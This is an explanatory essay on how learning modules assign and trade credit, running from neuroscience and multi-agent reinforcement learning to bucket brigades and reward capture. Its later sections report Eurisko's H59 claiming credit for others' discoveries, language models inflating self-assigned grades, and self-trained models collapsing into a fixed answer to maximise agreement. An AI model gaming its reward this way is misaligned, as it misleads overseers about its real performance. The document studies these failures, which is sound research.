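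In Byrnes's theory, these signals ultimately depend on the hypothalamus and brainstem, which evolution has largely wired in advance. Byrnes later named this part of the brain the steering subsystem. It trains the rest, perhaps 96% of the human brain by volume, which is useless at birth and has to learn everything. The theory fits the argument from selection well. Byrnes points out that the brain can hold something like 10,000 times as much information as the genome, so the genes could not specify most of what an adult brain contains, but they could more easily specify a part that trains the rest.

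This is still a theory, and Byrnes has partly withdrawn it. Its claim that so much of the brain learns from scratch was a working assumption, and Byrnes had not examined much of the evidence for it. In January 2023, Byrnes added a notice saying that the article contained important errors and referring readers to a later series for a revised account. According to the notice, most of the changes concern which brain structures do what, and the broad picture still holds.

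Birdsong offers a better test of whether a circuit can have its own teaching signal. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises for weeks until his own song resembles it. He often sings alone, and he gets no food for a good attempt. In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons that connect to Area X, a region involved in learning song. While adult finches sang, they sometimes played a sound over one syllable, so that the bird seemed to have sung it badly. The neurons' activity dropped after a distorted syllable. When the same syllable was left undistorted, their activity rose at the moment in the song when the distortion could have come.

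These neurons therefore signal how the bird's singing compared with what it expected. Experiments by other groups in 2018 showed that such a signal can drive learning. When researchers artificially activated the dopamine fibres in Area X after some versions of a syllable but not others, the birds gradually changed the syllable's pitch.

A distorting noise is an artificial mistake, though, and adult birds have already learned their song. In 2025 Gadagkar's group reported in *Nature* that when young finches were learning naturally, dopamine in Area X tended to be higher after attempts that came closer to the song the bird would eventually sing. Attempts followed by more dopamine also had more influence on later singing. This is strong evidence that an animal can train one of its circuits with an internal signal and no outside reward.

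The standard for judging the song is only partly innate. Finches inherit the tendency to memorise and copy a song, but each learns its particular song from a tutor. The dopamine signal is also not entirely local. A 2023 study found that when a male sang to a female, the same dopamine neurons responded less to mistakes and began to respond to the female's calls. Birdsong also resembles an actor with a critic more than it resembles C rewarding B, because the dopamine neurons evaluate the song but don't use it to produce anything further. Females choose mates partly by song, but none of these experiments shows how the teaching circuit evolved.

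### A slow process that corrects a fast one

An internal teacher can be wrong, and the animal it trains has no independent way to find out. Gwern Branwen argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that many systems handle this by learning at two levels. A fast inner process learns from frequent signals that may be misleading. A slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, acts on the final result and removes the systems whose inner signals misled them.

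Neither the outer process nor the inner one works well alone. Gwern compares learning only from the outer process to running a business whose only feedback on millions or billions of decisions is whether it goes bankrupt. In one comparison on Atari games, an evolutionary method that used only final scores needed 3 to 10 times as much experience as methods that traced credit back through the network. But an inner process can efficiently learn the wrong thing, as when A learns from B's credit to signal red leaves.

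Gwern's clearest example is a team of agents that DeepMind trained in 2018 to play capture the flag in a version of *Quake*. The aim was to win matches, but a win or a loss gives too little information to train a network with millions of connections, so each agent learned from internal rewards for events during play, such as capturing a flag. An agent could collect plenty of these rewards and still lose, for instance by scoring points alone instead of working with its team. The researchers therefore added selection across a population of 30 agents. They replaced agents that lost too often with altered copies of better ones, and the changes included how much internal reward each event gave.

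This example is closer to the argument from selection than DiscoRL is, because the outer process only compared results and copied the winners. It improved the internal rewards without needing to identify which ones were wrong. But the researchers chose which events could count as rewards, so selection only had to adjust an existing source of reward rather than create one.

The outer process also has to be able to copy what works. Gwern points out that companies vary and go bankrupt but can't reproduce themselves accurately. A successful firm's new division may turn out nothing like its parent, which may be why firms improve so much more slowly than bred animals or software. Even with perfect copying, selection is slow to remove a bad habit that does little harm. If the robot gets just as many apples when it also picks red leaves, selection won't remove the habit at all.

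## Is such a chain like a deal between agents?

Selection among whole robots can favour a C that rewards B even if C gains nothing by doing so. But in a deal, each side gains from the exchange itself, and C gives B part of its reward because B's signal is worth more to C than the reward it gives up.

Suppose C earns 4 per trial on its own and 10 with B's signal, and producing the signal costs B 1. If C pays B an amount p for the signal, then compared with having no deal

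$$\text{C gains } (10 - p) - 4 = 6 - p, \qquad \text{B gains } p - 1$$

Any payment between 1 and 6 leaves both better off. At 3.5, for example, each gains 2.5. The total gain is always 5, so the payment only determines how they divide it.

The range also depends on how well C can do without B. If C learns to earn 9.5 alone, the signal adds only 0.5, which is less than B loses by providing it, so no reward from C to B can benefit both.

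### What keeps C paying

Suppose C decides whether to pay after it has received the signal. By then C will earn 10 whether it pays or not, so in a single encounter it does best to pay nothing. If B expects this, B does best to stay silent, and C earns 4. Both end up worse off than they would with any payment between 1 and 6.

Meeting repeatedly can solve this problem, provided B can withhold its signal. Suppose each trial is followed by another with probability δ, and B never signals again after a missed payment. By skipping one payment, C saves p once but loses 6 − p in every later trial. On average there are δ/(1 − δ) later trials, so C does best to keep paying if

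$$p \le (6 - p)\,\frac{\delta}{1 - \delta}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p \le 6\delta$$

If the probability of another trial is 0.5, C will keep up payments of up to 3. If it is 0.9, the limit is 5.4. If it is below one sixth, C won't keep up any payment that covers B's cost.

C must also be able to detect whether B helped. If C rewards every signal, B can avoid losing 1 by sending random readings. If several modules send signals at once, C must identify which of them raised its reward from 4 to 10.

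In many systems B can't withhold its signal from C. C then earns 10 if it gives nothing away and 7 if it gives away 3, so a C that learns only from its own reward will learn to stop giving. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. In a game that agents play only once, giving away reward always leaves the giver worse off than giving nothing, whatever the others do. Adding gifts therefore creates no new stable outcomes, meaning outcomes that no player could improve on by changing its own choice alone. Repeated play can create some, because an agent can then act differently depending on whether it received a gift.

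The bucket brigade avoids the problem by giving C no choice. The program deducts C's bid whenever C fires, even if B would have signalled without receiving it. A rule from outside the exchange enforces the transfer, whereas in a deal B's threat to withhold its signal would enforce it. A programmer can supply such a rule in software, but in a brain it would have to come from evolution.

If B learns, it might also withhold its signal without any strategy. If its learning rule subtracts 1 for each signal, B will gradually send fewer signals that C doesn't reward. But this may take hundreds of trials, and in the meantime C learns only that not rewarding B saves reward.

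### Voluntary gifts

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether learning agents would come to reward each other if they could. Ten agents gathered apples worth 1 each in a simulated orchard. Apples regrew faster near other apples and never regrew in an area that the agents had stripped bare. Each agent could fire a beam that removed others from the game for 25 steps, or a beam that split a gift of 1 among the agents in range. Lupu and Precup compared three ways of funding the gifts:

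- With zero-sum gifts, the giver lost 1.
- With a fixed budget, each agent had 40 to give away per episode and could not keep any of it.
- With a replenishing budget, each agent received 1 to give away for every 2 apples it collected.

Only the zero-sum gifts were payments, since the two budgets added reward that no apple had supplied.

The agents became greedy both without gifts and with either gift budget, and their returns collapsed between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500. With zero-sum gifts, returns barely dipped, and the agents reached their best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

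Lupu and Precup attribute much of this apparent success to a side effect of the payments. Early in training the agents acted at random, so they sometimes gave gifts. They lost reward for giving only if another agent was in range, and they apparently learned to shoot their neighbours to avoid these losses. When apples became scarce, they already knew how to remove competitors. The gifts may also have encouraged restraint, because zero-sum agents harvested more sustainably for a while even when the researchers switched off both beams. But by the end of training, the agents in all three versions had stopped giving gifts. They could not tell each other apart, so they could not favour those that had given before.

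Temporary gifts can still be useful. Wang and colleagues studied a game in which two agents each earn 2 if both hunt a stag, while foraging always earns 1. Hunting alone earns −2, −6 or −10, depending on the version. Hunting together is stable, but an agent unsure of its partner tends to learn to forage. Gifts early in training offset some of the risk of hunting alone, so more pairs learned to hunt together, and those pairs then no longer needed gifts. This wouldn't work for B and C, because B loses something each time it signals and would learn to stop soon after the gifts ended.

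### Learning what to reward

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) addresses the delay between giving a reward and benefiting from it. In the smallest version of its Escape Room game, one of two agents can leave through a door for a reward of 10, but only if the other pulls a lever and takes a penalty of 1. Ordinary learners failed to cooperate, and giving them an extra action for rewarding each other helped in only some runs. The giver loses reward immediately, but the recipient's behaviour changes only after many updates, usually in later episodes.

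Yang and colleagues therefore gave each agent a separate incentive function, which sets the reward for each action another agent might take. The recipient first learns from these rewards. The giver then plays again with the changed recipient and adjusts the function according to its own external reward, minus a charge for the rewards it gave. If C rewarded B in this way, the benefit of changing a setting η of C's incentive function would be

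$$\frac{dJ_C}{d\eta} = \frac{d\theta_B}{d\eta} \times \frac{dJ_C}{d\theta_B}$$

before that charge. Here θ_B is a number that determines B's behaviour after learning, and J_C is C's external reward. This is the same chain rule as in backpropagation, but it passes through B's learning instead of B's output.

In 20 runs, pairs of these agents came close to the best possible total of 9, which is the 10 from the door minus the 1 for the lever. Groups of three, in which two agents had to pull the lever, came close to 8. In a harder game, apples grew only if an agent cleared waste from a river. One agent ended up doing the cleaning, while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. For a time, the apple collector rewarded successful cleaning more than missed shots at the waste. It later rewarded misses as well, probably because the cleaner by then rarely missed.

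This is good evidence that one learner can discover how to reward another for its own benefit. But the giver needs to know or estimate how the recipient learns. A version that used estimates also solved the Escape Room, though more slowly. The rewards also aren't quite payments because, as *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) points out, the incentive function sets them without taking them out of the giver's own reward. The charge for giving rewards affects only how the incentive function learns.

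Learning to reward others also doesn't always benefit the group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. When two of Yang and colleagues' agents played each other, they learned to cooperate, for a total of −2. But when one played against an ordinary learner, it rewarded its partner for cooperating while it defected, and the total fell to about −3.

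### Contracts that bind before anyone acts

If an agent has to commit to transferring reward before it acts, it can't back out after it has benefited. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do. The contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it. After that, the agents can still act as they like, but the transfers happen automatically.

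Suppose a contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma makes a defector pay the other player 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | −1 | −3 |
| Defect, no contract | 0 | −2 |
| Cooperate, with contract | −1 | −1.5 |
| Defect, with contract | −1.5 | −2 |

Without the contract, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but the contract makes cooperating the better choice. Both should accept it, since each then loses 1 instead of 2. In the robot, a contract could transfer 3 from C to B whenever B sends a useful signal, leaving C with 7 instead of 4 and B with a net 2 instead of 0. This would work even if B and C never interacted again.

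Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, with a wide enough choice of contracts, self-interested agents will always reach the highest possible total reward. The theorem requires that every agent can observe the whole state of the game and that only one agent can propose contracts. If two or more can propose, the total may fall short. The proposer also takes the whole gain. If C proposes, it needs to offer B only 1, but if B proposes, it could demand 6.

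The researchers compared contracts with voluntary gifts in five games with two, four and eight agents. In one game, cars had to let an ambulance merge, and each step of delay reduced the ambulance's reward by 100 and each car's by 1. Agents usually earned far more with contracts than with gifts or ordinary selfish learning. The clearest exception was a two-agent orchard so large that the agents hardly got in each other's way. In the harder games, though, agents often chose poor contracts when they had to learn the game and the contracts together. They did better when they first practised under random contracts and then learned which ones to propose. The researchers also designed the possible contracts by hand, so the agents mainly had to learn how much reward to offer.

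Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, proposed a simpler agreement, in which agents commit once, before the game, to share fixed proportions of their future rewards. They calculated how much each agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice. If C promises B a share s of its reward, signalling reduces B's own reward by 1 but raises what C gives it from 4s to 10s. B therefore gains by signalling if s is more than one sixth, and C can keep almost five sixths. C doesn't have to check whether B helped, because B automatically receives more when it does. But if C's reward depended on a hundred other modules, noise from all of them would affect what B receives. Willis and colleagues also found games in which many agents would have to share almost all their rewards.

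*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation. Six language models from 2024 and 2025 played four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with instructions to maximise its own points. The results are on a scale from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| A single game with no support | 7% |
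| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| Changing partners, with a record of each partner's past games | 32% |
| The same, plus the records of those partners' partners | 23% |
| A mediator that plays for the agents that delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

In theory, every arrangement except the single game can support full cooperation, so the differences among them reflect what the models managed in practice. Meeting the same partner repeatedly worked much better than seeing a stranger's record. Selfish optimisation can strengthen a deal if the terms are right. In a simulated population where the more successful models spread, cooperation rose to nearly 100% under repeated play, mediation and contracts, but fell further in the single game.

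### Do brain cells need a deal?

Modules can help each other for different reasons. In trade, C rewards B for its signal. In reciprocity, C does something useful for B later, without having to give B a reward. Modules with a common interest gain from the same result, so B would benefit from helping C even without a reward or a favour in return.

One objection to market models of the brain is that brain cells have a common interest, because they share a genome and none of them can reproduce without the animal. Workers in an ant colony may be a better comparison than competing firms. If so, there is no reason to expect neurons to withhold useful signals or bargain with each other.

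The objection is convincing about motives, but a common interest doesn't identify which of a cell's actions helped. A reward shared by every cell would be noisy, like any broadcast, a problem Wolpert and Tumer (1999) also describe in *A Survey of Collective Intelligence*. A payment from C could still show a perfectly cooperative B which signals to repeat, so in a brain it would make more sense to see the payment as information than as an inducement.

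An experiment first reported in 2025 shows how hard learning can be even when two agents have a common interest and the helper loses nothing by helping. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards placed two agents in a small grid world with two locked doors and a single key. An agent earned 0.5 for opening its own door. Each earned another 1 if both doors were open, so the agent that used the key first had to drop it for the other. Neither was told when the other had dropped the key, so an agent that found the key could not tell whether the other had already held it.

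Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning methods, several designed to assign credit within teams. All nine opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open made no difference. When the agents also received a record of their own last action, they could connect dropping the key with the later reward, because their networks had memory. A basic policy-gradient method then did much better than chance, but the three more elaborate methods tested with it still failed.

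The successful agents' results still varied widely. Malenfant and Richards reduced this variation by adding a correction for how the shared reward changes as the agents learn. The correction worked best when each agent calculated it from its own behaviour alone, although the agent had to know which part of its reward was shared. In this task, the helper could learn without payment or a sign of gratitude, but it had to remember what it had done.

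### When helping has a cost

Dropping the key was free, whereas B's signal costs 1. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied costly help between two agents. Each has to choose an option in its own case, and one option is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which. To do so, it has to give up 0.35 that it could earn from a simple question and pay a cost k. In the main test, a script controlled the partner, so helping always led to a team reward of 1. If the helper receives a share α of that reward, helping benefits it when

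$$\alpha > 0.35 + k$$

With k = 0.1, the helper needs more than 45% of the reward to have an incentive to help, although helping benefits the team whatever the helper's share. This gap is an example of moral hazard, in which an agent does the work but receives only part of the benefit.

Three language models started helping when the share was close to the predicted one. Over nine values of k, the average error was 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus also helped in 46.3% of the decisions where helping left it worse off, and Fable 5 did so in 97.9%. Both models had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and in their explanations they sometimes gave priority to keeping the partner from an unsafe choice. A deal therefore describes some models' behaviour well but not Fable's, since Fable would have helped in return for much less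 than what it lost by helping.

In another test, a method that rewrites a model's instructions raised the team success of Muse Spark 1.1 from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which the model paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The model had learned that the option with the highest visible value was always unsafe in these cases. When Malenfant removed this pattern from the cases, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, to zero. If C found a similar shortcut, it would earn 10 without B, and B's signal would be worth nothing to it until the shortcut failed.

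### Choosing what each module wants

The designer of an artificial system can avoid bargaining by choosing each module's reward. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) start with a score for the whole system, which they call the world utility, and ask what private rewards would lead many separate learners to raise it. A designer who sets the agents' rewards doesn't need the auctions or similar devices that economists often use to elicit honest information, because economists have to work with the desires people already have.

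Payments are only one possible design. Wolpert and Tumer describe money as a link between agents, in which one account can rise only if another falls. Such a link will raise some world utilities and lower others, so a designer can't assume that a market will suit every goal.

A good private reward has to rise only when the collective result rises. It should also depend mainly on the agent's own actions, so that the agent can learn from it. The best-known reward of this kind is now called the difference reward:

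$$D_i = G(\text{what all agents did}) - G(\text{the same, but with agent } i \text{ doing a fixed default action})$$

G is the world utility. Agent i's choice can't affect the second term, so any change that raises D_i raises G by the same amount. The subtraction can also remove most of the noise from the other agents. In the earlier coin-flipping example, if the default is 0, each module's difference reward equals its own flip, so a single trial is enough to isolate that module's effect.

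The second term is hard to calculate because the robot can't observe what would have happened without B on the same trial. It has to repeat the trial without B, simulate it, or learn to estimate the result. Having such an estimate doesn't guarantee success, since COMA learns a comparison of this kind and was one of the nine methods that failed in the experiment with the key.

If the default action is silence, a difference reward equals a producer's worth in the neural marketplace. In a strict chain, these values add up to more than the reward the robot receives, so they can't serve as payments, but the excess is harmless if the modules use the values only to learn.

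## How can a network of modules create reward from nothing?

Difference rewards give out more credit than the robot earns but still push every module towards more apples. Other kinds of surplus credit can teach the modules the wrong thing, and credit can also go wrong without any surplus. In minting, a module gives credit without losing any and without external reward to back it, as when B credits A with 6 but keeps its own 6. A parasite collects credit without improving the result, like a spare interpreter that sends the same signal as B at the same time. In capture, a module gains influence over what counts as reward, as C would if it could enter the number of apples itself.

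### The arithmetic of a loop

Suppose A and B each credit the other with 0.9 of whatever credit they receive, and neither loses anything by it. A receives 10 from outside. It credits B with 9, B credits A with 8.1, A credits B with 7.29, and so on. Each round trip multiplies the credit by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so A's account grows to

$$10\,(1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots) = \frac{10}{1 - 0.81} \approx 52.6$$

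B's account grows to 47.4, so a single reward of 10 has become 100.

If each transfer were subtracted from the sender's reward, the modules would transfer the same amounts, but A would keep only 5.3 and B 4.7, for a total of 10. The modules would then have to learn from what they keep, because A alone would still receive 52.6.

The growth depends on the product of the two factors. If A passes on twice what it receives and B passes on 0.4 of what it receives, the product is 0.8 and A's account levels off at 50. If B's factor rises to 0.6, the product is 1.2, so each round trip brings A 20% more than the one before and the credit grows without limit. If the product is exactly 1, A receives another 10 on every round trip without another apple.

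For a larger network, let M_ij be the fraction of module j's credit that j gives to module i. Let r be the list of external rewards and c the list of total credits. Then

$$c = r + Mr + M^2 r + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} r$$

where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite for every possible r only if the spectral radius of M, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. Roughly, the spectral radius is the factor by which circulating credit grows at each step in the long run. For A and B it is the square root of the product of their factors, or 0.9 in the original example.

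A simpler test is often enough. If every module gives away less in total than it receives, the spectral radius is below 1. With many modules, even small factors can fail this test. If each of ten modules credits every other module with 0.12 of what it receives, one unit of credit becomes 1.08 units at the next step.

In a chain without loops, all the eigenvalues are zero, so credit can't grow forever, however large the factors are. This is why backpropagation could safely send the messages 1, 2 and 5 back through the linear robot.

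Even when a loop settles, the resulting credit can be misleading. Suppose C closed the gripper and received 10, while A and B built up 52.6 and 47.4 by passing credit back and forth. A builder who removed the module with the least credit would remove C. The modules may also learn to change their factors. If B raised its factor from 0.9 to 1, A's credit would grow to 100 and B's to 90, so B would nearly double its credit by passing more to A. If B instead lost the credit it passed on, the same change would leave it with nothing.

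### Where Holland's economy leaked

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, has complained that Holland's economy of rules did not require credit to be conserved, so money could be created from nothing. *A Local Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Feedforward and Recurrent Networks* (Schmidhuber, 1989) describes the ordinary payment between rules as one in which the suppliers gain only what the winner loses, so the extra money must come from somewhere else.

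The most likely source of the extra reward is the arrival of new rules, though this is an inference, since the complaint doesn't name a mechanism. In Schmidhuber's summary of Holland's economy, a mutated agent with some starting money replaces each bankrupt one. Unless that money comes from another agent, the system becomes richer without earning any reward from outside. Suppose a new rule starts with a strength of 20, buys from B on every trial and never earns anything. With c = 0.1, it pays B 2, then 1.8, then 1.62, for a total that approaches 20. If rules like this keep replacing one another, B can survive indefinitely on their starting strength.

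Schmidhuber's first remedy, in a 1987 thesis, was a set of programs in which competing agents could create other agents, connect them and assign credit to them. Only external reward and consumption could change the total credit. He reported only a few small experiments and acknowledged that the available computers were far too weak for the self-modifying behaviour he hoped for.

The remedy of 1989, the neural bucket brigade, applied conservation to a neural network. Its units compete in small groups, and only the unit with the largest total input in each group fires. Every connection has a positive weight, and the weights themselves serve as money. When a unit helps to activate another, the connection between them gives up a small part of its weight to the connections that activated the first unit one step earlier. As set out in Schmidhuber (1990), *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal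 and External Feedback*, the weight from unit i to an active unit j changes by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\lambda\, c_{ij}(t) + \frac{c_{ij}(t-1)}{net_j(t-1)} \sum_{k} \lambda\, c_{jk}(t) + \eta\, c_{ij}(t)$$

Here c_ij is the connection's contribution, which equals its weight if unit i has just fired and is otherwise zero. net_j is the total input to unit j, and the sum is over the active units k that j feeds. λ is the fraction that a connection gives up. The last term is the external reward, which applies only if j is an output unit and has done something useful.

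Suppose connections with weights of 3 and 1 activate a unit, which then activates another through a connection with a weight of 2. If λ is 0.1, the last connection loses 0.2, and the two earlier ones gain 0.15 and 0.05. Holland's rule would give them equal shares. The sum of the weights changes only when reward enters the network or when connections from input units lose weight, because input units have no incoming connections to receive it.

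In Schmidhuber's experiments, λ and η were both 0.005. A connection to a correct output unit therefore regained exactly what it lost, while a connection to a wrong one regained nothing.

The method learned some standard small problems. One was XOR, in which the network has to output whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Over 20 runs, the network found a solution after an average of 619 examples, or about 155 for each of the four input patterns. But most solutions were unstable, and as few as five more rounds of training could spoil them. The network needed about 674 presentations of each pattern to reach a solution that survived 100 further examples. With two hidden units instead of three, it found solutions but never stable ones.

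On a harder task, the network had to pass eight patterns through a narrow middle layer and reproduce them. Learning this took 1,364 presentations per pattern, even though the experimenter helped by rewarding connections to the correct output unit when that unit had failed to fire. Backpropagation seemed to be about ten times faster on this task and roughly as fast on XOR. Schmidhuber noted that nobody had proved that the bucket brigade must work as desired, either in rule-based systems or in neural networks. Conserving credit stopped the network from creating reward from nothing, but it did not ensure that credit reached the right connections.

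### Parasites that keep honest accounts

Parasites can thrive even when every payment balances. Suppose a new rule P responds to A's signal as B does and posts the same message. C then splits its usual payment of 10 equally between B and P, which together still pay A 10. The total credit is unchanged, and the robot picks no more apples than it did without P.

The genetic algorithm is then as likely to breed from P as from B. After eight more copies, ten rules share C's 10, so each has a strength of only 10 and bids 1. A mistaken rule with a strength of 20, which classifies the apple as a leaf, would now bid 2 and outbid all of them. The parasites have taken so much of B's income that the robot can lose a skill it had learned.

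Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes a more general kind of parasite, a rule that gains wealth by activating useful rules without really contributing. Grefenstette's losing rule was an extreme case, since its income came from a rich finishing rule while it turned safe positions into defeats. A buyer could avoid such suppliers if it judged intelligently whom to pay, but dividing credit well is very complex, and the buyers in a classifier system are tiny fragments of a program. Holland therefore needed a fixed payment rule, and a fixed rule can't single out useless suppliers.

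A program called Eurisko produced a parasite that needed no buyer. Douglas Lenat built Eurisko at Stanford to discover useful concepts and new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Fleets it designed won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982. Eurisko gave each heuristic a worth between 0 and 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat (1983) recalls in *EURISKO* that he and his colleagues were excited by it but could not at first understand what made it so good. They eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

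Lenat could not easily prevent this trick, because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He finally put a small part of the program in a protected layer that the heuristics could not modify. Like P, H59 collected credit for other rules' work, but it came closer to capture because it altered the record from which Eurisko calculated worth.

The opposite mistake also occurred when another heuristic classed all machine-made heuristics as terrible and directed Eurisko to delete them. By luck, Eurisko chose that heuristic as one of the first to delete.

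Demski's two-part system needs similar protection for the part that predicts. He finds the division unsatisfying because practical goals should influence which things a system tries to predict, but allowing this would weaken the protection.

### Traders that vote on reward

Gaining control of the reward itself is often called wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) traces the name to experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food.

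The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed a model of a mind in which many small traders could create reward by buying votes on which actions and states deserve it. The traders also bet on what the mind will observe, bid for control of its actions and vote on what it should value. They earn money by predicting well or by taking actions that bring reward or raise expected future value, and they spend it on bids, votes and computation. Traders that do similar computations can merge to save money. Ngo calls the model messy and offers it only as the best available so far.

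One reader objected that the model would lead to wireheading by default. A trader could get rich by making good predictions, buy enough votes to make reward very easy for itself to get, and then keep collecting it. It would have earned all its money legitimately, and every later payment could balance.

Ngo replied that competition would limit this. If a rich trader votes for a reward of 10 for pressing a button, other traders will bid for the right to press it. Once the bids approach 10, pressing the button brings almost no profit. To profit, the rich trader would have to reward something only it could do, which is much harder to arrange. But the reader pointed out that the trader already has most of the money. If its rivals can afford to bid only 2, it can win the auction for slightly more and gain almost 8 each time, even though anyone could press the button.

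Ngo also suggested that extra spending on votes should have diminishing returns, perhaps through quadratic voting, in which v votes cost v². A trader that spends 100 then gets 10 votes, while 100 traders that spend 1 each get 100 votes together. This weakens a rich trader considerably, but only if it can't split itself into 100 small ones. The reader agreed that diminishing returns would help, though they would also slow the adoption of good new ideas.

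Ngo also replied that other traders would still earn money by predicting observations. A rich trader could cut off this income by keeping the mind somewhere dark where nothing happens. But most traders would give that outcome a very low value, so the plan would work only for a trader that already held much of the wealth.

More fundamentally, Ngo did not think a model of real minds should make wireheading impossible. People join cults, for instance, and then look for evidence that the cult is right. The aim would be to choose settings for the model that make wireheading rare. The reader thought the only real solutions were to force some exploration or to give money to other traders at random, and found both unsatisfying.

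They came closer to agreeing on another point. The reader argued that real learning has some ground-truth reward that doesn't depend on votes. Ngo would represent this reward as a subsidy to certain traders, such as one that detects social status and that evolution has connected to the brain's reward system. The subsidy would limit capture as long as the other traders couldn't vote to remove it. The model is only a sketch, and nobody in the exchange tested it in a simulation.

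### Language models that mark their own work

Africa and Ting tested capture directly. They had two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, do a task and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. In one training version the grade was the reward, while in another the models still graded themselves but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. Both versions used the same instructions, so any extra grade inflation in the first came from the model's control of its reward.

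When Llama wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles and its own grades served as the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when the reward was external and Llama did not grade itself. On average, the self-rewarded grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92. The gap was still about 0.55 when the grades did not affect the reward, so much of the overconfidence existed without any incentive. The incentive mattered less for judging whether film reviews were positive, where the gap was about 0.20. On simple sums, Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75 while also inflating its grades.

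A short proof shows why inflating the reward is attractive. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, manipulation always yields 1, and honest work yields at most r < 1 on average. The model can manipulate at any time, so honest work can never lead to higher future reward than manipulation does. Manipulation is therefore better by at least 1 − r. If honest summaries would earn 0.2, a perfect self-grade earns 0.8 more.

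A popular method makes the capture less obvious by taking a vote among the model's own answers. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward depends only on agreement among these answers, so no credit comes from outside. But agreement is evidence that an answer is correct, because a model that keeps reaching the same result by different routes is often right.

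At first, this works well. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model with 32 answers per question. On two sets of problems, it did about as well on new problems as a model trained with the correct answers, and at its peak it solved roughly twice as many as before training. On a third, harder set, its accuracy rose just as fast at first but began to fall after about 400 to 600 training steps, while the model trained with correct answers kept improving.

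The agreement reward suddenly rose as accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question, which maximises agreement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that, after 846 training steps, correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated problem about a spinning wheel, and received full reward for both.

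He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the gains and the collapse. Let p be the probability that the model gives the current majority answer. If training fully optimised the reward at each round, the new probability p′ would satisfy

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the previous model. With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. If that answer is right, the model improves greatly without learning anything new about the question. If it is wrong, a correct answer that started at 35% falls to about 4%. Actual training moves only part of the way in each round. Provided the same answer keeps its majority and training keeps making it more likely, He and colleagues prove that its probability converges to 1. *Consistent Paths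 Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for whichever answer the model starts out thinking most likely.

He et al. also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using its own confidence as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. Yet training on six problems with mostly wrong answers helped the model solve two others, apparently because its confidence was a better guide to correctness on those two. The method could therefore be useful on small sets of problems without causing a collapse.

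On a large training set, nearly every version eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The form of the collapse depended on the reward. One method used the product of the probabilities of all the words in an answer as the reward, which favours short answers. If each word has a probability of 90%, a ten-word answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-word answer scores 0.00003. Methods that rewarded low average uncertainty produced repetitive answers instead, because a repeated word is easy to predict.

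Agreement can also stop being informative before accuracy falls. *From the Inside Out*, another study from March 2026, tracked a model training on competition problems and reports that agreement rose much faster than in training with correct answers. Accuracy levelled off at around step 125, soon after agreement reached its limit.

Several newer methods are designed to delay or prevent the collapse. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one that compares answers across related questions and one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. These reduce the bias, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

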